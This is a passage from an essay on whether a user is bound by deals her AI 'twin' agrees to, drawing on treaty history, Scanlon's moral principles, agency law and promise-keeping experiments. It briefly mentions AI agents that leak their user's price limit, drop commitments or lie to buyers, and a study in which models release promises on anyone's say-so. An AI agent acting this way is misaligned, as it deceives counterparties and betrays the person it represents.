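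That explains why Dodds won, but people can break promises that nobody paid for. Whether he broke one depends on what the postscript meant. It could mean only that the offer would lapse on Friday, or that Dodds wouldn't withdraw it before then. According to the extract in *Dickinson v Dodds 1876 2 Ch D 463* (2010), Dickinson claimed the second, saying Dodds intended him to "absolutely have until that time the refusal of the property". If he was right, Dodds broke his word and still won the case. The message in Case D is clearer, since "hold" can hardly mean anything but a promise not to withdraw the offer.

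It seems Dana can be bound even though Omar hasn't replied. Someone who texts a sick neighbour that she'll bring him soup at six should bring it even if he hasn't texted back. Gilbert's account of promises as joint commitments seems too strict here, because it implies that Dana isn't bound until Omar has openly expressed his readiness too, perhaps by writing "Thanks, I'll let you know."

Agreement on one point is usually conditional on the rest. If Dana and Omar settle on $310 and then can't agree about the trailer, either can walk away. While they are still talking, though, Dana shouldn't go back to $330 for no reason, because Omar may have given up something else to get $310.

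A limit isn't an offer. If Dana says "I can't go below $300," Omar can't make a deal by replying "I accept," and Dana may still ask for $340. If Dana's twin reveals her limit, as models did in Liu's tests, Omar can bargain harder, but he has no right to buy at that price. Context can make the same figure an offer, as when Omar asks "What will you sell it for?" and Dana answers "$300."

### How negotiators avoid committing themselves too early

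Negotiators often say that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". This lets them settle points one at a time and keep the right to revisit them. If Omar accepts $310 because the trailer is included, and Dana then finds that the trailer belongs to her sister, Omar can reopen the price. The phrase doesn't allow either of them to agree to a point they already plan to take back.

A negotiator can also make the whole agreement subject to someone's approval. A union's representatives may reach a pay deal that takes effect only if the members vote for it. The employer knows this from the start, so the members don't break a promise by voting no.

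States have the most detailed rules of this kind, in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Under Article 7, a negotiator normally shows authority by producing "full powers", a document that names who may represent the state and for what. The states' practice can make the document unnecessary, and some officials, such as heads of state, don't need one. Under Article 8, a signature by someone without authority has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it.

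Even an authorised signature doesn't always bind the state. Under Article 12, a signature is binding if the treaty says so, if the negotiating states agreed that it would be, or if the state made this intention clear in the full powers or during the talks. Article 14 sets matching conditions for when a treaty needs ratification. Ratification here means the approval a state gives before it is bound, even when its negotiator followed every instruction. It differs from the ratification that makes an agent's unauthorised deal binding.

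A representative can also sign *ad referendum*, which makes the signature provisional until the state confirms it. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties*, written by UN legal experts as the basis for the convention, explains that a confirmed signature normally counts from the day it was made. Some governments wanted to let states name a later date when confirming. The Commission thought it undesirable to write this into the rule, because a state could then choose between the dates based on what had happened since signing.

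A user could adopt any of these arrangements, but the other side must know about it. The Commission points out that a state can make its consent depend on ratification only if the other states agree or it notifies them. Dana can likewise reserve final approval by writing "I confirm every sale" in her listing. If she tells buyers to agree a price with her twin and only later says she has to approve it, she is adding a condition to a promise she has already made.

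### From a duty to ratify to a free decision

Rulers once had much less freedom to reject what their envoys had signed. Szymański's Polish history of ratification, *Instytucja ratyfikacji umów międzynarodowych i konsekwencje zmiany jej charakteru prawnego* (2012), describes how writers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries compared an envoy to a private agent. If the envoy had kept within his powers, the ruler had to ratify. The envoy's full powers commonly contained the ruler's promise to do so. Ratification could be very quick. Spain ratified its border treaty with Portugal two days after they signed it on 13 January 1750. Pufendorf went further and thought ratification superfluous, according to *The Obligation to Ratify Treaties* (1919).

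The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel, writing in 1758, took a position between the old view and the modern one. He thought that whatever an envoy promised within his powers bound his ruler. But he observed that rulers now reserved the right to ratify, which made it safer to give envoys wide powers. Even then, a ruler couldn't honourably refuse without "strong and substantial reasons", and in particular had to prove that the envoy had departed from his instructions. If Dana had reserved the right to confirm sales on these terms, she could turn down the $260 price in Case B, which was below her floor, but not the $320 price in Case A.

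The Dutch jurist Cornelius van Bynkershoek argued in 1737 that a treaty always needed ratification to be valid. According to Szymański, his view had little influence until the American and French Revolutions gave elected assemblies a part in making treaties. An assembly that debates a treaty has to be able to reject it, so ratification could no longer be a duty.

The two views conflicted over Florida, which Spain's negotiator, Luis de Onís, agreed to cede to the United States in 1819. John Quincy Adams had predicted in *Diary Entries on the Adams-Onís Treaty* that if Onís signed within his powers, it would be too late for opponents in the king's council to object. Onís had even told Adams that his instructions would have allowed him to give up Mexico, according to *The Obligation to Ratify Treaties*. The US Senate approved the treaty two days after the signing, but King Ferdinand took 20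 months to ratify it. Meanwhile, Spain wanted the United States to recognise land grants the king had made in Florida, according to Emerson Kent's *His Catholic Majesty cedes... East and West Florida*. Adams refused to accept new conditions and replied that the king was absolutely obliged to ratify.

In a passage that Szymański quotes, the British jurist J. L. Brierly wrote in 1936 that a state has no legal "nor even a moral" duty to ratify what its envoys have signed. He added that refusing is "a serious step which ought not to be taken lightly".

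The history supports two kinds of review by a user. Dana might check only whether the twin followed her instructions, and if it did, she should confirm the deal. Or she might decide freely whether she wants the deal. States moved to the second kind because they had parliaments to consult. Dana has none, and she reviews instructions that she gave herself, so she is more like King Ferdinand than the Senate. But she can still keep a free decision if she tells buyers about it before they bargain, and "I confirm every sale" would normally do that.

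Dana is free to decide either way, but she does have to decide, because Omar bargained on the understanding that she would read the result and say yes or no. If she leaves it unanswered for a fortnight to see whether anyone offers more, she is using the review for something other than that decision. The Commission worried about this kind of advantage when governments asked to choose their date of confirmation. Spain's delay went further, because the king took a treaty his envoy had already negotiated and used it to ask for better terms.

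### May Dana withdraw on Thursday?

If Dana had written to Omar herself, she would have to keep the offer open until Friday. In Case D the twin wrote the message, so what Dana had told buyers also matters.

Suppose Dana's listing said "Agree a price with my twin and come and collect it." The twin's promise to hold $310 probably binds her, so she shouldn't withdraw on Thursday, and if Omar says yes before the time runs out, she owes him the bicycle at that price. She might argue that she promised only to honour the price Omar and the twin agree on, and they haven't agreed on one yet. But she invited Omar to bargain with the twin, and people can't easily bargain without knowing how long a price will last. Holding a price for a day or two is also an ordinary part of selling. Priya could have done the same without asking, and few people would think she had gone beyond her job.

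This is so even if another buyer offers her $340 on Thursday morning. She can ask Omar to release her, and perhaps offer him $15 for agreeing, but he may refuse. The result would be different if the twin had promised to hold the $310 price until next summer. Omar could see that someone selling a bicycle is unlikely to want to hold it for a year, so that promise would go beyond what Dana left to the twin.

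If the listing said only that the twin answers messages, Dana has promised Omar nothing and may withdraw. She should do so when she reads the message on Thursday, because her silence could otherwise count as agreement, as it could with the lessons.

If she had written that she confirms every sale, the twin could promise Omar only that $310 would remain the proposed price until Friday. He would know that she might refuse even if he accepted. Withdrawing on Thursday would break no promise, and it would save him from spending another day considering a deal she had already decided to refuse.

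A twin can also bargain with twenty buyers at once, which makes it easy to promise the same bicycle to two of them. Vattel says a ruler deceives his new ally if he makes a treaty without mentioning an earlier secret one that might prevent him from keeping it, unless he can fully compensate the ally. If Dana knowingly lets her twin tell several buyers that it will hold the bicycle for them, she deceives them in the same way, and selling to whoever replies first doesn't excuse her.

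### Concessions the user never meant to honour

Suppose Dana's listing says that she confirms every sale. Her twin offers to include a $30 lock if Omar raises his bid from $300 to $320, and he does. Dana then writes that she'll confirm the $320 but not the lock.

If she has only just realised that she needs the lock for her new bicycle, she may say so, but Omar's bid should then go back to $300. It is worse if she planned from the start to let the twin offer the lock and then withdraw it. She made no binding promise, but she deceived Omar about what he could get by raising his bid. She also can't fully undo the damage, because she now knows that he can afford $320. Car buyers complain about the same trick when a salesman agrees on a price, goes to check with his manager, and comes back with a higher one that the two had planned.

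*Good Faith in Treaty Relations* describes a presumption that states negotiating a treaty have proposed nothing illusory. A concession that the user always intends to cancel is illusory. The law is less strict about the bargaining stage. Article 15 of the International Law Commission's 1966 draft would have required states that had agreed to negotiate a treaty to avoid acts tending to frustrate it, but the final convention omits this requirement. States may have wanted to remain free to act during talks, and bad faith at that stage would be difficult to prove. Neither reason makes it honest for Dana to offer a lock that she'll never hand over.

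Dana may not have planned anything, since agents in tests have dropped commitments without a user telling them to. The first time this happens, it is probably a software fault. But if she notices that her twin regularly wins higher bids by promising extras that it later drops, and she keeps accepting those bids, she becomes responsible for the deception.

### "My twin can't commit me"

Dana might hope to avoid all of this by announcing that nothing her twin says commits her. If Omar reads the notice before he bargains, she has no duty to carry out the deal or to hold a price until Friday. Those duties would have come from a promise to stand by what the twin agreed, and she has told him she makes no such promise.

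Saying "My twin can't commit me" doesn't remove Dana's duty not to deceive Omar. He learns from this notice that she might refuse a deal, but not that she has already decided to refuse it, or that her twin may lie about the bicycle's age or invent a rival buyer. If Dana knows the twin lies in these ways, the notice doesn't excuse her.

Dana may also have duties while Omar waits for her answer. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must not defeat its object and purpose until it makes clear that it won't join. A similar moral duty seems fair between Dana and Omar. If her twin has agreed on $320 and she has told him she'll decide by Saturday, she shouldn't swap the good wheels for worn ones on Friday and then confirm the sale. But she can end the wait at any time by telling him no.

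If Dana gave a franker notice, such as "My twin may bluff, and I may ignore whatever it agrees to", Omar couldn't complain that she had misled him about either. Poker players don't wrong each other by bluffing, because they all know it is part of the game. But a buyer who believed Dana's notice would have little reason to offer the twin anything.

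## What does the user owe when the promise does not bind?

Suppose Dana has no promissory obligation to sell at $260 in Case B. She had honoured her twin's sale of a lamp in March, but it never occurred to her that Omar would take this as a sign that the twin's deals were final. She now refuses to sell the bicycle below her $300 floor, and Omar has already spent $40 on a van. If she wrote back only "I never promised you anything", she would be right about the promise, but most people would think she had treated him badly.

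### Duties that don't need a promise

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon describes two strangers on opposite banks of a river, each with the other's weapon. The spear's owner leads the boomerang's owner to expect his weapon back in return for the spear, so the boomerang's owner throws the spear across. The spear's owner then takes it and walks off into the woods, leaving the boomerang where it fell. Nobody promised anything, and the strangers may share no custom of promising, yet the spear's owner has clearly wronged the other man.

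Scanlon's Principle M forbids getting somebody to do something by leading him to expect a return that you don't intend to give, if you can foresee that he'll lose significantly by it (quoted in full in Lee 2010, *Scanlon's Principle M*). Dana hasn't broken it, because she never set out to trick Omar.

Two of his other principles also cover people who mislead others by accident. Principle D (due care) requires a person to take care not to give others reasonable but false expectations about what she'll do, if she has good reason to think they would lose significantly by relying on those expectations. Principle L (loss prevention) requires a person who has given someone such an expectation, deliberately or carelessly, to take reasonable steps to prevent the loss.

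Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023) explains that Principles D and L let a person give a warning or pay compensation instead of doing what the other expects, but Principle F, Scanlon's principle for promises, doesn't. Principle F also applies when nobody has relied on the promise. In Scanlon's example, a man asks you to promise not to tell an embarrassing story about him. You must keep quiet even though he would have acted the same without your promise. D and L concern losses, so they give Omar no claim if all he has done is look forward to cycling.

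Scanlon's account seems to justify demanding much less of Dana than of someone who promises. Thomsen (2011), in *Providing Assurance on Scanlon's Account of Promises*, explains why Scanlon demands a lot of promisers. Anyone who doesn't want to be bound can add "but I may change my mind", which is a small burden compared with how much people value being able to count on each other. Dana couldn't have added this to the $260 message because she didn't know the twin was sending it, but she could have put a general warning in her listing with about the same effort. So Scanlon's comparison of burdens seems to support a duty to be careful, but not a duty to sell.

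### What Dana owes Omar

Dana should warn buyers before they bargain. She can foresee that someone who thinks he has bought a bicycle may pay to collect it, and she can prevent this without revealing the lowest price she would accept. She might write, "My twin sometimes agrees to prices I can't accept, so wait to hear from me before you spend anything on collection." A general warning like "AI can make mistakes" would help much less, because Omar wouldn't know from it that the sale might be cancelled.

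Once Dana learns of the $260 deal and decides to refuse it, she should tell Omar immediately. Principle L applies to her only if she misled him deliberately or carelessly, but she should tell him even if she was careful and the software failed. A message takes a few seconds and could save him $40. We would likewise expect a passer-by to tell someone waiting at a bus stop that it has closed. If Dana delays and Omar hires the van in the meantime, she is responsible for the $40, even if she wasn't responsible for the twin's mistake.

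Dana must also return anything Omar has given her. If he paid the $260 through the marketplace, she should send all of it back. Lawyers call his claim to this money the restitution interest. Fuller and Perdue, in *The Reliance Interest in Contract Damages*, explain that when someone gives a promiser something of value and she doesn't perform, a court may make her give it up so that she doesn't gain at his expense. They are discussing broken promises, but the reason is at least as good when there was no promise, since Dana then has no claim to the money. She owes this whether or not she was careless. If the twin had agreed to take $240 and an afternoon's work on Dana's fence, and she had let Omar do the work, she should pay him what it was worth, since she couldn't give it back.

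Whether Dana owes the buyer for the van depends on how each of them behaved. If her listing said that the twin only answers questions, she gave fair warning and he took a risk. If the listing didn't say what the twin could do and he could easily have asked, they might fairly split the $40. If the twin passed itself off as Dana, he had no reason to ask, so she should pay all of it. After the lamp sale, she should probably pay all or most of it too, because she had given him good reason to think the twin could sell.

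### The bicycle or the van

American contract law distinguishes two ways of measuring what Omar is due. In the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, as reproduced in Open Casebook's *Remedies*, a person's expectation interest is his interest in being as well off as if the other side had performed. His reliance interest is his interest in recovering what he lost by relying on the contract.

If Dana had sold at $260, Omar would have gained $90 on the bicycle and spent $40 on the van, so he would be $50 ahead. He is now $40 behind. It would therefore take $90 to satisfy his expectation interest and $40 to satisfy his reliance interest.

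The table compares what Dana could do, supposing that the bicycle is worth exactly $300 to her.

| What Dana does | Effect on Dana | Omar, compared with never having met the twin |
|---|---|---|
| Warns him before he hires the van | $0 | $0 |
| Refuses to sell and pays nothing | $0 | $40 worse off |
| Refuses to sell and pays for the van | $40 worse off | $0 |
| Sells at $260 | $40 worse off | $50 better off |
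| Offers the bicycle at $300, and he accepts | $0 | $10 better off |

Selling at $260 would cost Dana no more than paying for the van, and it would leave Omar much better off. She may well decide to sell him the bicycle at that price, which would be kind. But she could also offer it at $300. Omar would then have a use for the van and end up slightly ahead, and she would get her minimum price. He needn't accept, since he may not want to deal with her any more. If he declines, she should pay him what she owes for the van.

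Someone who judges actions only by their total benefit would want the sale to go ahead, because the bicycle is worth more to Omar than to Dana. But the total benefit is the same whether he pays $260 or $300, so this view gives him no claim to the lower price.

Scanlon's principles don't give Omar one either. They required Dana to warn him while a warning could still help, and they now require her to compensate him if she was careless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Judith Jarvis Thomson sees a promise as an invitation to rely on the promiser, and on her kind of theory, breaking a promise wrongs someone only if he suffers a loss. This explains why the van matters so much to Omar's complaint. But Dana herself would have had to invite him to rely on her, and here the invitation came from the twin.

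Under section 90 of the same Restatement, judges can enforce a promise because someone relied on it, but Open Casebook's *Promissory estoppel* notes that they may limit the remedy "as justice requires". Even a judge who thought Dana had made a promise might therefore award Omar only the $40.

If a promise is just an undertaking to perform or pay, as Holmes thought a contract was, then promising and owing compensation are not very different. According to Feldman (2015), Shiffrin objects that morality forbids breaking a promise and doesn't merely require compensation for it. Suppose Dana had promised Omar the bicycle and then paid him $90 instead. He would be no poorer, but he could still say that she had broken her word. If she never promised, and she pays for the van, he can complain only that she was careless.

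### The Caudine Forks

A famous dispute about refusing to honour an unauthorised promise comes from Roman history. In 321 BC the Samnites, a people of the southern Apennines, trapped a Roman army in a mountain pass called the Caudine Forks. According to the Roman historian Livy, who wrote about three centuries later, the two consuls in command and their officers promised peace in exchange for their soldiers' lives. The Samnite commander, Pontius, made the soldiers pass under a yoke of spears, kept 600 horsemen as hostages and let everyone else go.

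In Rome, one of the consuls, Spurius Postumius, told the Senate that the promise didn't bind the Roman people because they hadn't authorised it. He proposed that Rome surrender everyone who had made the promise, including himself. Rome handed them over, but Pontius refused to take them and said that if the Romans rejected the peace, they should put their army back in the pass. Many modern historians doubt parts of this story, and some think Rome kept the peace for several years. But later writers on law argued about Livy's version.

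Grotius called this kind of promise a sponsion, which he defined as a promise that affects the supreme authority of a state, made by people who have no commission from it (Neff 2013, *On treaties and sponsions*). He held that a sponsion doesn't bind the state until the state ratifies it. If the Samnites had wanted to bind Rome, he wrote, they should have kept the Roman army in the pass and sent envoys to ask the Senate and people for terms. Omar could similarly have asked Dana before he hired the van, and asking her would have been far easier.

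Grotius also considered what the people who made the promise owe if the state rejects it. They might compensate the other side, restore the earlier situation, or surrender themselves. He thought compensation fitted Roman civil law, surrender was the usual practice, and restoring the earlier situation fitted equity, as two Roman tribunes had argued at the time. In Livy's account, Rome was about to surrender the tribunes along with others, so they had a strong reason to prefer another answer, though theirs may still be a good one.

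Vattel agreed that a sponsion doesn't bind the state, because both sides can only hope that the state will ratify it. But he thought that whoever makes one at least promises to try to get it ratified. Postumius hardly did that, since he argued against the peace he had made.

One of Burlamaqui's principles in *Of compacts made during the war, by subordinate powers* is that people may not enrich themselves at another's expense, so a sovereign may have to carry out a deal that his minister had no power to make. He mentions the Caudine Forks only in his last sentence, where he says that his principles make the case easy to judge. Rome got its army back through the promise, so this principle seems to require that Rome either keep the peace or give up what it had gained.

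Pontius's demand was still terrible. The soldiers had a claim to their own lives, whatever their consuls had promised, so the state had no right to return them. The Samnites had also obtained the promise by threatening to kill the soldiers. Dana's case is much easier because she can send back $260 without harming anyone, and then she no longer profits from the twin's words. She therefore doesn't need to carry out the whole deal, which Burlamaqui would sometimes require of a sovereign.

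Surrendering the consuls was a poor remedy in any case. It would have punished them but left the Samnites with neither peace nor the army they had trapped. Omar would gain even less if Dana deleted her twin and sent him a screenshot as proof.

### When the agent cannot pay

Burlamaqui also says that a minister who exceeds his commission must compensate the other side himself. Modern law has a similar rule for private agents. Suppose Priya, the friend who sold the bicycle in the earlier example, tells Omar that she may sell at any price, and agrees to $260. Nothing Dana has said or done supports Priya's claim, so Dana isn't bound. Under section 6.10 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, Priya has implicitly guaranteed that she has authority. She must compensate Omar for his loss, including the gain he would have made from the sale, so he could claim $90. She would not be liable if she had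 told him that she gave no such guarantee, or if he had known that she lacked authority.

In *Collen v Wright* (1857), the English case that established the doctrine, a land agent leased out a farm on terms the owner hadn't authorised. The tenant sued the owner and lost, then recovered damages from the agent's estate. Ham explains in *Breach of warranty of authority* that the agent is liable even if she acted in good faith, and may have to cover what the other side spent on suing the principal. He adds that the agent may owe less if the principal couldn't have performed anyway, for example because of bankruptcy.

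This rule also makes moral sense. When Priya says she can sell the bicycle, she vouches for her own authority, which is close to making a promise of her own. That may be why she owes $90 and not just the $40 for the van. Omar would now have the bicycle if she had had that authority.

A twin can write the same sentence, but it can't pay anyone $90. Some people are in a similar position under the law. Under section 3.05 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, almost anyone can act for a principal, but how far they are personally liable depends on their legal capacity. So a ten-year-old at a yard sale may be able to sell a lamp for her mother, yet not be liable if she had no permission to sell it.

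With a twin, only Dana, Omar and the company that supplied it are left to bear the loss. Section 6.10 was written for people and companies, so applying it to software requires some guesswork about who takes Priya's place.

Dana doesn't seem to be the right person to pay the $90. If she vouched for the twin's authority in her listing, she already owes Omar the bicycle under her own promise. If she didn't, charging her $90 would give Omar the full value of a promise she never made. She should pay for the harm her own carelessness caused, which is at most the $40.

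The company may be in Priya's position if it made a claim like hers. Suppose it labels every twin "authorised to sell" without checking what each user has allowed. It has then vouched for the authority of thousands of twins, which buyers can't easily check, so it seems fair for it to owe Omar the $90. If one sale in a hundred went wrong like this, the average cost would be 90 cents a sale, which the company could add to its fees. If it made no such claim but sold a twin that ignored price floors, it should take responsibility for that fault, and Dana could fairly ask it to repay whatever she gave Omar for the van.

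Sometimes nobody owes Omar compensation. If Dana's listing said that the twin only answers questions, the company made no claim about the twin's authority, and the product worked as well as anyone could reasonably expect, then Omar relied only on what the twin said and must bear the cost of the van himself. Even when he can recover the $40, perhaps nobody owes him the $90 for the lost bargain, because nobody with the authority to offer him that bargain did so.

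### Bound in all but name

One might object that these duties bind Dana in practice even if she made no promise. Suppose Omar hasn't hired a van, but has turned down a similar bicycle for $270 because he thought he had bought Dana's. He would have gained $80 on it, and someone else has now bought it. If Dana was careless enough to owe him the whole $80, refusing to sell costs her twice the $40 she would lose by selling at $260.

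van Roojen, in *Scanlon's Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe*, points out that Principle F can apply even when nobody has made a promise. So it might seem that Dana has to sell whether or not she promised. But she must still have deliberately given Omar the assurance, knowing that he wanted it, and in this version of Case B she didn't know that he had taken anything as an assurance.

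Dana also keeps some freedom that a promiser wouldn't have. If she writes to Omar before he turns down the other bicycle, she owes him nothing more. If she had promised to sell, telling him that she had changed her mind wouldn't release her, however early she did it. If she decides that she can't part with the bicycle, perhaps because her father built it, she can pay the $80 and keep it, and Omar has no right to insist on the sale.

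In other cases this freedom may be worth very little. Suppose a bakery owner carelessly lets her twin offer a man a job, and he resigns from his current job to take it. If he can't get his old job back, compensating him could cost months of wages, and she might find it cheaper to employ him. The objection is right that she has little practical choice, which is a good reason not to let her twin make job offers without her approval. But she owes him so much because he gave up his job, and if she had phoned him before he resigned, she would have owed him only an apology.

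## Do people feel bound by promises they did not make themselves?

Most people would probably hand over a bicycle a friend had sold for them. It is less obvious how they would feel about a sale their digital twin had made. In related work, economists have tested whether people act on a promise that someone else made to the person they are dealing with.

### Vanberg's switched partners

People might keep promises because they want to keep their word, or because they don't want to disappoint someone who is counting on them. These reasons are hard to tell apart, since a promise usually supplies both. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated them in an experiment with 192 students in Jena, Germany. Each student played eight rounds, always with new people. A round went like this:

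1. Two students chat by computer, sending two short messages each. They don't yet know which of them will make the decision.
2. The computer picks one of them as the chooser. She can keep €14 and leave her partner with nothing, or she can "roll". If she rolls, she gets €10 and her partner has a five in six chance of €12.
3. In half the pairs, the computer gives the chooser a new partner, who has been chatting with somebody else. The chooser learns about the switch and can read her new partner's chat. The partner knows only that a switch was possible.
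4. The chooser decides. Her partner guesses what she will do, and she then guesses what the partner guessed.

Rolling costs the chooser €4 and gives her partner €10 on average. About 79% of the students promised in the chat that they would roll. The table shows what choosers did after promising.

| Whom the chooser faced | Share who rolled | How strongly she thought the partner expected it (0 to 1) |
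|---|---|---|
| The person she had promised | 73% | 0.80 |
| Someone with a promise from another player | 54% | 0.76 |
| Someone with no promise from anyone | 52% | 0.62 |

Choosers realised that a partner who had received another player's promise was counting on them, and the small difference between 0.80 and 0.76 could easily be chance. But they rolled much less often for that partner than for one they had made a promise to, and hardly more often than for one who had received no promise.

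This counts against the idea that Omar's hopes alone would make Dana feel bound. But the chooser in Vanberg's game hadn't appointed the other player to represent her, and he had promised only what he himself would do. She was more like a new café owner whose predecessor had promised a customer a free coffee. The new owner might give him the coffee, but she wouldn't be breaking her word if she didn't. Dana chose her twin and sent it out to sell her bicycle, so she might feel differently about what it agreed to.

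### Later experiments

Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, varied what people expected from a promise the chooser had made herself, rather than from someone else's promise as in Vanberg's test. Their 280 students in Los Angeles played a similar game, in which paying in full cost the chooser $4 and gave her partner $12. After the chooser had sent her message and the partner had agreed to play, a random device determined whether the chooser could pay anything. Both players knew whether the chance that she could was five in six or one in six. Choosers said in advance what they would pay in each case if they could.

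Students who had promised to pay gave $7.08 on average when their partner had good reason to expect money, and $6.48 when the partner had little. Among those who hadn't promised, the difference was too small to be reliable. A partner's expectations therefore seem to matter much more to people who have made a promise. However, the students chose whether to promise, so those who did may already have cared more about other people's expectations.

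The closest thing to a replication of Vanberg's study gave mixed results. Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Promises, Expectations & Causation*, used his game with 192 students in Rome, but told players whether the chance of a switch was 25% or 75%. When a switch was likely, 58% of choosers who kept their original partner kept their promise. Among choosers who had made a promise but were switched to a partner holding someone else's, only 28% rolled. When a switch was unlikely, the figures were 51% and 47%, which is no real difference. Partners expected more when a switch was unlikely. Their higher expectations didn't make choosers keep their own promises more often, but did seem to make them act on other people's promises more often.

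The way people communicate may matter too. In a later experiment in Rome, with 226 students, only the chooser could send a message. Choosers rolled almost as often for a partner who had received someone else's promise (70%) as for one who had received their own (74%), and less often for a partner who had received no promise (59%). This is close to the opposite of Vanberg's result. Perhaps his players, who wrote back and forth, felt they had reached an agreement with a particular person. *Promises or Agreements?* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence that people are most inclined to keep a promise when the other person has promised something in return.

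A sale involves promises on both sides, but Dana took no part in the conversation where they were made. So it is hard to say which of these experiments better predicts how she would feel.

A promise's effect also depends on whether the other person receives it. In *Why do people keep their promises?*, Schwartz, Spires and Young (2018) varied whether the computer delivered the messages, and found that promises influenced the people who made them only if the other player received them. Promises that arrived after the other player had decided whether to trust had a smaller effect. So if Dana privately tells her twin that she'll honour its deals, she may feel little obligation to a buyer who never hears about it.

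### Agreeing to terms without reading them

Dana's position also resembles that of someone who signs a contract without reading it. *A Psychological Account of Consent to Fine Print* (Wilkinson-Ryan, 2014) examines how people judge such a person. In its first study, 100 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, read about Kevin, who activates a new credit card without reading the contract that comes with it. A month later he discovers a $5 fee for paying his bill online. Some participants first read that the contract was 2 pages long, and others that it was 15.

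Among participants given the short contract, 76% thought it reasonable to expect Kevin to read it, compared with 34% of those given the long one. Yet 86% of the short-contract group and 82% of the long-contract group said he had consented to the fee, and the two groups blamed him about equally. After seeing both versions, participants blamed him slightly less for not reading the long contract. Still, more than 80% in both groups wanted a ban on hidden fees of this kind.

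People might similarly say that Dana consented to whatever her twin agreed to, because she switched it on, much as Kevin activated his card. Unlike Kevin, though, she had no terms to read when she did so.

Wilkinson-Ryan's second study suggests that such judgements aren't very reliable. She asked 149 people about customers who hadn't read an insurance policy or a car warranty. George's home insurance, for example, didn't cover valuable items unless he had told the insurer about them. Some participants also read that a leak from upstairs had ruined his baseball cards. People who knew about damage like this were more likely to say that the customer had consented to the term, but a leak can't change what George agreed to before it happened. Wilkinson-Ryan thinks people like to believe that the world is fair, so when something bad happens to someone, they look for ways he brought it on himself.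 If she is right, people who hear that Dana's twin sold her bicycle for $40 below her floor may be too quick to say that Dana agreed to it.

People can also feel bound when they aren't. In *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2020) found across four studies that fine print discourages people from complaining even when a seller has deceived them. *Justifying Bad Deals* mentions employees in California who turned down better jobs because of contract clauses that no court there would enforce. If Omar lied to Dana's twin to get a lower price, Dana might see "Agreed" in the app and think she has to sell, although she doesn't.

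People can also make the opposite mistake and excuse themselves too easily. Mittlaender Leme de Souza (2024), in *Incomplete Promises and the Norm of Keeping Promises*, studied promises that didn't cover what later happened. Promisers adjusted their beliefs in ways that let them break these promises without feeling guilty. But people with nothing at stake also found it more acceptable to break an incomplete promise than a complete one. If Dana promised to honour her twin's price without mentioning software faults, she may be too lenient with herself about a price she blames on a fault. She would do better to ask a friend with nothing to gain whether she is still bound by her promise.

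### Promises made by an AI

Experiments that test whether people feel bound by a deal an AI made for them are hard to find, though one may exist. The Project Deal participants handed over their goods, but they had agreed beforehand that the trades would be real. Other recent work addresses different questions. For example, *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tests AI models instead of people, and finds that larger models drop a promise when anyone says they may, even though only the person owed should be able to release them.

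*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) studies people's judgements about crime rather than promises. In one scenario, an AI tells a person to make money, and the person decides to do it by hacking bank accounts. Participants mostly blamed the person. In versions where an AI did the hacking, they blamed the AI more than the human who had told it to make money.

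If people think about sales the same way, they would blame the twin more than Dana for agreeing to $260. But we still wouldn't know whether they think she has to sell. Someone could blame Priya for forgetting the floor and still think Dana owes Omar the bicycle.

A direct test could use Vanberg's switch. Each seller gets a mug and tells a twin the lowest price it may accept. The twin bargains with a buyer and agrees a price. The experimenter then offers the seller $4 more than that for the mug, so honouring the deal costs her money. Half the sellers face the buyer who bargained with their own twin. The others face a buyer who agreed the same price with another seller's twin. Only the sellers know about the switch, so all the buyers have equal reason to expect a mug. If sellers honour their own twins' deals more often, they probably have some reason beyond not wanting to disappoint the buyer.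 If the gap were as large as Vanberg's, about 100 sellers in each group would usually be enough to detect it.

Other groups of sellers could show what affects whether people keep the deal. One group would appoint a person to bargain instead of a twin. Another would see and approve the price before the buyer heard it. If that group kept the deal far more often, it would suggest that people feel much less bound by a price they haven't seen. In a third group, the twin would go below the seller's limit. The experimenter should also ask people outside the game whom they blame and how wrong it would be to refuse, because sellers might go through with a deal just to avoid an awkward conversation.

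### From what people feel to what Dana owes

If nearly all sellers in this experiment honoured their twins' deals, and sellers outside the laboratory did the same, Omar could reasonably expect to get the bicycle even if Dana's listing said nothing about what the twin could do. This matters to expectation theories, but an expectation alone doesn't make a promise. A baker who gives children a biscuit every Saturday leads them to expect one, but she hasn't promised it. Under Scanlon's Principle F, Dana is bound only if she deliberately assured Omar of the sale. Figures about other sellers can't show that she did, though they could show that she should have foreseen his reliance, which would give her more reason to warn him.

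The findings would matter more to a convention theory, because if people generally honour their twins' deals and think it wrong not to, something like a convention already exists. But Rawls also requires the convention to be just, which a survey can't show.

On the normative power theory, it matters what Dana communicated, so even if everyone else felt bound by their twins' deals, it wouldn't follow that she had given her word. She also wouldn't be free to break a promise just because many people do. In Vanberg's game, 27% of choosers broke a promise to the person they were facing, but that doesn't show those promises weren't binding.

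Evidence can still help show what Dana communicated, because custom settles what words and gestures mean. Researchers could show people a listing with a twin behind a "Make an offer" button and ask whether the twin's acceptance closes the sale. If nearly everyone says yes, and Dana knew when she put the button there that people would understand it that way, she has told Omar that she'll stand by the twin's price.
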